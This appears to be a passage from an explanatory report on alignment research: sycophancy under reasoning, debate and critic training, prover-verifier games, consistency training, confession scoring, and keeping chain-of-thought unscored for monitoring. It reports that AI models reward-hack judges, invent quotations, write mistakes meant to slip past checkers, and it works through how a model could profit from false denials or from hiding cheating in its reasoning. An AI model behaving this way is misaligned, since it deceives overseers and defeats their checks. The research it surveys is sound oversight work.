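| GPT-3.5 | 32% → 24% | 77% → 44% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% → 14% | 50% → 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% → 25% | 51% → 18% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38% → 8% | 84% → 21% |

Reasoning made five of the six models less sycophantic, often by a large margin. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the two most resistant models without reasoning, became more sycophantic. The comparison is less informative for o3-mini, which does hidden reasoning even when the prompt asks for only the answer. Models were also easier to sway when their original answer was wrong, as one would expect if they gave way mainly when unsure.

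When a model still adopted the suggested answer after reasoning, the reasoning often contained a calculation error, an invented fact or a contradiction that led to that answer. On questions without a correct answer, such as everyday moral dilemmas, the models were more sycophantic and tended to leave out opposing arguments. Reasoning may therefore make sycophancy rarer but harder to notice, because readers may trust an answer more when they see several steps of working.

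Feng and colleagues also tracked the internal activity of the three open models, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and found that their leaning towards one answer or the other often changed as they reasoned. This is compatible with Mirtaheri and Belkin's results, since their probe ranked two responses correctly 65–82% of the time, and the reasoning could still change the outcome in many cases.

Longer reasoning doesn't seem to make models consistently more or less sycophantic. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that work with images as well as text, and found only a weak link between the length of their reasoning and how often they gave sycophantic answers. Longer reasoning went with more sycophancy in some models and less in others.

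None of these experiments trained models of several sizes on the same reward, so they can't isolate the effect of capability. Most of the models are small, and even the larger ones are well behind the leading systems of 2026. The clearest changes came from training. Howe and Carroll's model stayed the same size throughout, and its reasoning became more strained as it got better at earning its reward. A larger model might have found better arguments for the option it had learned to recommend, or it might have followed the principles.

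### A tendency without a wish

Howe and Carroll take the term "motivated reasoning" from Kunda, who applied it to people who want a conclusion to be true, but their model need not have wanted anything. Training made one recommendation more likely, along with text that leads up to it. If training had created something like a wish for quick payoffs, we might expect it to affect other kinds of task too, but the researchers tested the model only on the kind of choice it had trained on.

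Their experiment meets Kunda's standard for detecting a directional goal, because they compared copies of a model that had opposite training on the same kind of question. Each copy argued for the option that had earned its reward. This kind of comparison can reveal a pull towards a conclusion in both people and models, but it can't show that the pull is a wish. Researchers have other grounds for calling it a wish in people.

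Mirtaheri and Belkin use the same term for something different. Their models followed a hint but left it out of the explanation, so the written reasoning was unfaithful, meaning it did not report what had produced the answer. Howe and Carroll point out that reasoning can be faithful and still motivated. A model's internal process might be biased towards one option, and its text might report that process accurately. Checking the text against the internal activity would then find no mismatch.

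Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies of what they call anthropomorphic misalignment need stronger evidence to support critical safety decisions. Rationalization is a safer word for these results than motivated reasoning, because it requires only that something other than the stated reasons settled the conclusion. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers could rationalize without preferring either answer. In Howe and Carroll's experiment, the researchers chose the reward themselves, so it is a plausible candidate for what settled the conclusion. What settles a conclusion is much harder to identify in a commercial model that has learned from millions of people's preferences.

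## Training signals for questions that have no answer key

A developer can write a policy on which dangerous requests a model should turn down, but no policy can list every request. When someone asks how to pick a lock, or whether an essay's argument is sound, no program can look up the right response. Human approval can serve as the training signal instead, but training on approval also rewards mistakes the rater misses. Researchers have proposed other signals based on features of the settings where human experts do well. They mostly test these signals on questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, so that they can tell whether the training worked.

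### Two models and a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training models through debate. Two equally capable models argue over the answer to a question. A person or a weaker model picks the winner, and training rewards it. Suppose one model claims that a request for an address breaks a privacy policy. Its opponent replies that the address belongs to a shop and that the policy covers only private homes. A judge who could not have analysed the whole request can still check whether the policy says that.

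Debate is meant to provide an opponent who punishes mistakes, as an opponent in bridge punishes a careless bid. But a debater wins by convincing someone, whereas the rules determine who has won at bridge.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with questions about long science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story but the judge could not, though a program marked which quotations came from the text. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

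| What the judge had to go on | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two possible answers | 48% | 60% |
| A single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

The researchers then made the arguments more persuasive by generating several versions of each and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. Human judges were also better calibrated after a debate than after talking to one adviser.

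Some of this success probably came from getting passages of the story to a judge who had not read it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used nine sets of questions, and in six of them the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate still worked better than a single adviser, but on those six sets it was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone, and the weakest judge did better without it.

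Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the adviser chose which answer to argue for. Judges found it equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. In a debate, judges noticed wrong choices much more often, although they also rejected more correct ones.

### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates why debate helps only in some cases. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic based on the same model agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

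| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. These judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge at this, and judges did much less checking of their own once they had a critic, summarising the disagreement as if it were testimony.

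Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that both conditions may partly reflect general ability. They also found that almost all the benefit came from the critic's first response, and that further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

### Training models to win

The experiments described so far did not use the judge's verdicts to train the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to report that this training made judges more accurate. An earlier attempt had found no significant gain.

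*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the most detailed training results. The researchers trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The model played both the solver and a critic that tried to show the solution was wrong. A weaker model, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, voted eight times on whether to accept each solution. If six of the eight votes accepted it, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress.

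They first trained a solver without a critic, and it learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks written as if by the judge or the critic. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

Accuracy stayed close to its peak for much longer with a critic. The peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without a critic. A solver trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The researchers think the stability matters more than the two extra points. Without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy begins to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

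The critic's instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But its reward was higher whenever the judge rejected a solution, and by the end it rarely confirmed one. It pointed out steps that the solver really had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of the problems. When the researchers tried instructions that encouraged it to attack, it ended up behaving the same way.

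In early trials, the critic won almost every debate by writing long answers, which the judge was biased towards. A limit of 50 to 150 words stopped this but also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply restored much of the lost accuracy, although its replies contained bold type, capital letters and further accusations.

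In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic, using the true answers. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well. When they rewarded it for persuading the judge to reach the correct verdict, the critic improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too reluctant to change its first assessment.

### Truth or rhetoric

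A debater's reward depends on the verdict, so debate rewards truth only if true claims are easier to defend before that judge. True claims were easier to defend in Khan and colleagues' experiment, and the advantage of arguing for the right answer grew as debaters became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues also found an advantage for the truth in their 2024 experiments, but it did not clearly grow with persuasiveness. In both studies the judges had something to check, either a verified quotation or a step in an argument.

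The results with people are encouraging but modest. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used debates about little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser had no clear effect. But the judges chose between two statements, so guessing would have been right half the time.

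Model judges improved less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The models had not been given mistaken beliefs in that comparison and were already right most of the time, so their accuracy had less room to rise and more room to fall. The figures therefore don't show that people are better judges of a debate. The difference would still matter in practice, because training needs so many verdicts that developers would have to get most of them from models.

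*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives more reason for concern. It tested how well models could persuade people in conversation. When people were unsure of the answer, models were equally persuasive whether they argued for the truth or a falsehood. Falsehoods were less persuasive than the truth only with people who were already confident of the truth. The truth also had a smaller advantage when models did the persuading than when people did.

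An opponent could expose some of those falsehoods, but a judge who is unsure and can't check either side's claims may choose the better speaker. This danger is greater when the judge must decide whether an argument is sound than whether a sum is right. Kenton and colleagues tested only mathematics in their 2026 experiments, and they warn that judges may find persuasive nonsense much harder to detect in subjects without verifiable answers.

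### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Developers can also reward a model for showing its work clearly. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that rewarding a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems made its solutions harder for people to evaluate in limited time. They therefore trained a large model, the prover, together with a smaller one, the verifier.

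The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The prover randomly receives one of two roles. It earns a reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect solutions in the sneaky role. The researchers then retrain the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, so that it learns to catch the tricks that worked before.

The helpful prover must never earn more for a convincing mistake than for an unconvincing correct answer. Let v be the verifier's estimate that a solution is correct. A reward with this property is

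1 + v for a correct solution, and 0 for an incorrect one

A correct solution with v = 0.4 then gets a reward of 1.4, and rewriting it to raise v to 0.9 increases the reward to 1.9. A wrong solution gets 0 even if v is 0.95. If the reward were v alone, as in training on approval, that wrong solution would get the highest reward.

As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though only a model had served as the verifier. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The training therefore also taught the model to write mistakes that people overlook, which it could do whenever it was told to play the sneaky role.

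Training the helpful prover to write clear solutions left it more accurate than before but less accurate than a model rewarded for correctness alone, a loss that the researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to translate its solutions into a form that a verifier can check. Legibility seemed to improve without any loss of accuracy, but that judgment was qualitative, and the paper leaves tests with people for future work.

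The verifier works something like a professional norm, because a step earns credit only if someone else can follow it. The sneaky prover is an opponent that keeps the verifier from accepting steps just because they look clear.

But the method still needs known answers, which Kirchner and colleagues used both to train the verifier and to reward the prover. To apply it to policy questions, a developer would have to train on mathematics and hope that the prover would also write checkable arguments about policy.

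A checkable solution also doesn't necessarily show how the model reached its answer. The translator justifies an answer that another model has already chosen, which is a form of rationalization. This does little harm in a proof, where a reader can check every step, but it matters more in a policy judgment, where a reader can follow each step and still not see which considerations the writer left out.

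### The same answer with and without a cue

In consistency training, a developer records how a model answers a question, adds a cue that should make no difference, such as "I think the answer is B", and trains the model to answer as it did before. The training signal is the difference between the two answers, so the method uses no judge and the developer doesn't need to know which answer is correct.

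Consistency training resembles Lord, Lepper and Preston's remedy of asking people to imagine that a study had found the opposite. It is meant to remove the model's incentive to please the user. A developer can give the same model both versions of a question separately, whereas a philosopher who has read one trolley problem can't judge the next as if they hadn't.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and users then suggest answers to it. These are invented figures for how many it gets right:

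| | No suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 40 | 85 |
| After perfect consistency training | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The model now keeps the 20 correct answers it used to give up when a user made a wrong suggestion. But its answers to the 40 questions it got wrong on its own are still wrong, and the training now counts them as correct. The training has also taught the model to ignore correct suggestions, so it loses 25 correct answers. A developer could avoid that loss by training only on wrong suggestions, but identifying them would require an answer key.

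The same thing can happen with a policy. A model that mistakenly treats every question about chemicals as dangerous will turn away a student whether or not the student flatters it. Because the model is consistent, the training won't correct the mistake.

The developer also has to decide which cues are irrelevant. A user's opinion is hard to classify, because the user sometimes has knowledge that the model lacks.

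Removing one irrelevant influence may not remove others. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) tested whether a version of GPT-3.5 trained to resist users' suggestions also became more consistent when a question was reworded. The researchers wrote ten versions of each of 600 questions and measured how much the answers varied, on a scale where 0 means the answer never changes and an even split between two answers scores 1. The trained model was no more consistent. It scored 1.10, the same as a comparison model, while the original model scored 1.01. Similarly, the impartiality of the judges in Kahan's experiment did not extend beyond the law.

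### A separate score for owning up

In December 2025 OpenAI described a training method it calls confessions. After finishing a task, the model reports on its own conduct, and OpenAI scores the honesty of that report separately from its performance on the task. The aim is that the model gains nothing by hiding what it did.

Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 by taking a forbidden shortcut, and keeps that reward whatever it later says about what it did. A grader then judges its account, and an accepted account earns another 1. If the grader accepts 90% of truthful admissions but catches only 30% of false denials, an admission earns more on average (0.9) than a denial (0.7), even though the grader misses most lies.

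Now suppose that an admission and a denial the grader catches both forfeit the reward for the task. An admission still earns 0.9 in total. A denial earns 2 when the grader misses it, and the average over all denials, caught or missed, is 1.4. Denial now earns a higher reward than admission, so the two scores have to stay separate.

The grader still needs a way to check the confession. Developers can set up a task with a tempting shortcut and know for certain whether the model took it. In other tasks, the grader has to rely on a record of what the model did. If it misses 95% of false denials in the example, a false denial earns 0.95 on average, and the model again has an incentive to lie. If the grader accepts admissions too readily, a model could earn its reward by confessing to things it never did.

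A grader can more easily check whether a model deleted a file than whether it read a policy fairly. A model that has reasoned its way to a convenient reading may report that it followed the policy, and a grader with the same blind spot will accept the report. The forensic experts Murrie and Boccaccini studied would probably have passed such a test, since they sincerely believed that other people were biased and they were not. Scoring the report separately removes the incentive to hide a known fault, but it can't reveal a fault that neither the model nor the grader recognises.

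### Reasoning that nobody marks

Developers can also decide what not to score. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains this kind of restraint. Training penalises a model when its final output shows an intention to misbehave. If nobody scores the reasoning, the intention may still appear there, where a separate program can flag it.

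Scoring a model's reasoning could teach it to hide cheating. Suppose a programming model can work honestly on a hard task and score 0.6 on average, cheat and write about the plan in its reasoning, or cheat while its reasoning looks innocent. If the grader sees only the finished program and the cheating usually works, both kinds of cheating score 0.9. If the grader also reads the reasoning and gives open cheating 0, hidden cheating still scores 0.9. Training then favours hidden cheating over honest work, and the developer loses the evidence of cheating that the reasoning had provided.

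Tetlock could catch experts who misremembered their forecasts because he had written down what they said at the time. A model's chain of thought can serve as a similar record if training hasn't rewarded the model for making it look good.

Developers can break the rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's report that graders saw the reasoning during some of the training of its recent models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which included evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor. In a separate evaluation, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to make monitoring meaningfully harder, and that models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor.

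Even if the record of a model's reasoning survives, the reasoning itself has not been corrected. Howe and Carroll's reward also ignored the content of the reasoning, yet their model's arguments became more strained. Leaving reasoning unscored removes the incentive to disguise a rationalization, but the reward for the final answer can still encourage the model to rationalize.

If developers keep discarding versions of a model whose reasoning looks suspicious, they may end up selecting one whose reasoning only looks innocent. They can avoid this by instead changing the task or how they score the answer. For example, if the reasoning shows that a model has been writing programs to pass two easy tests, they can add more tests.
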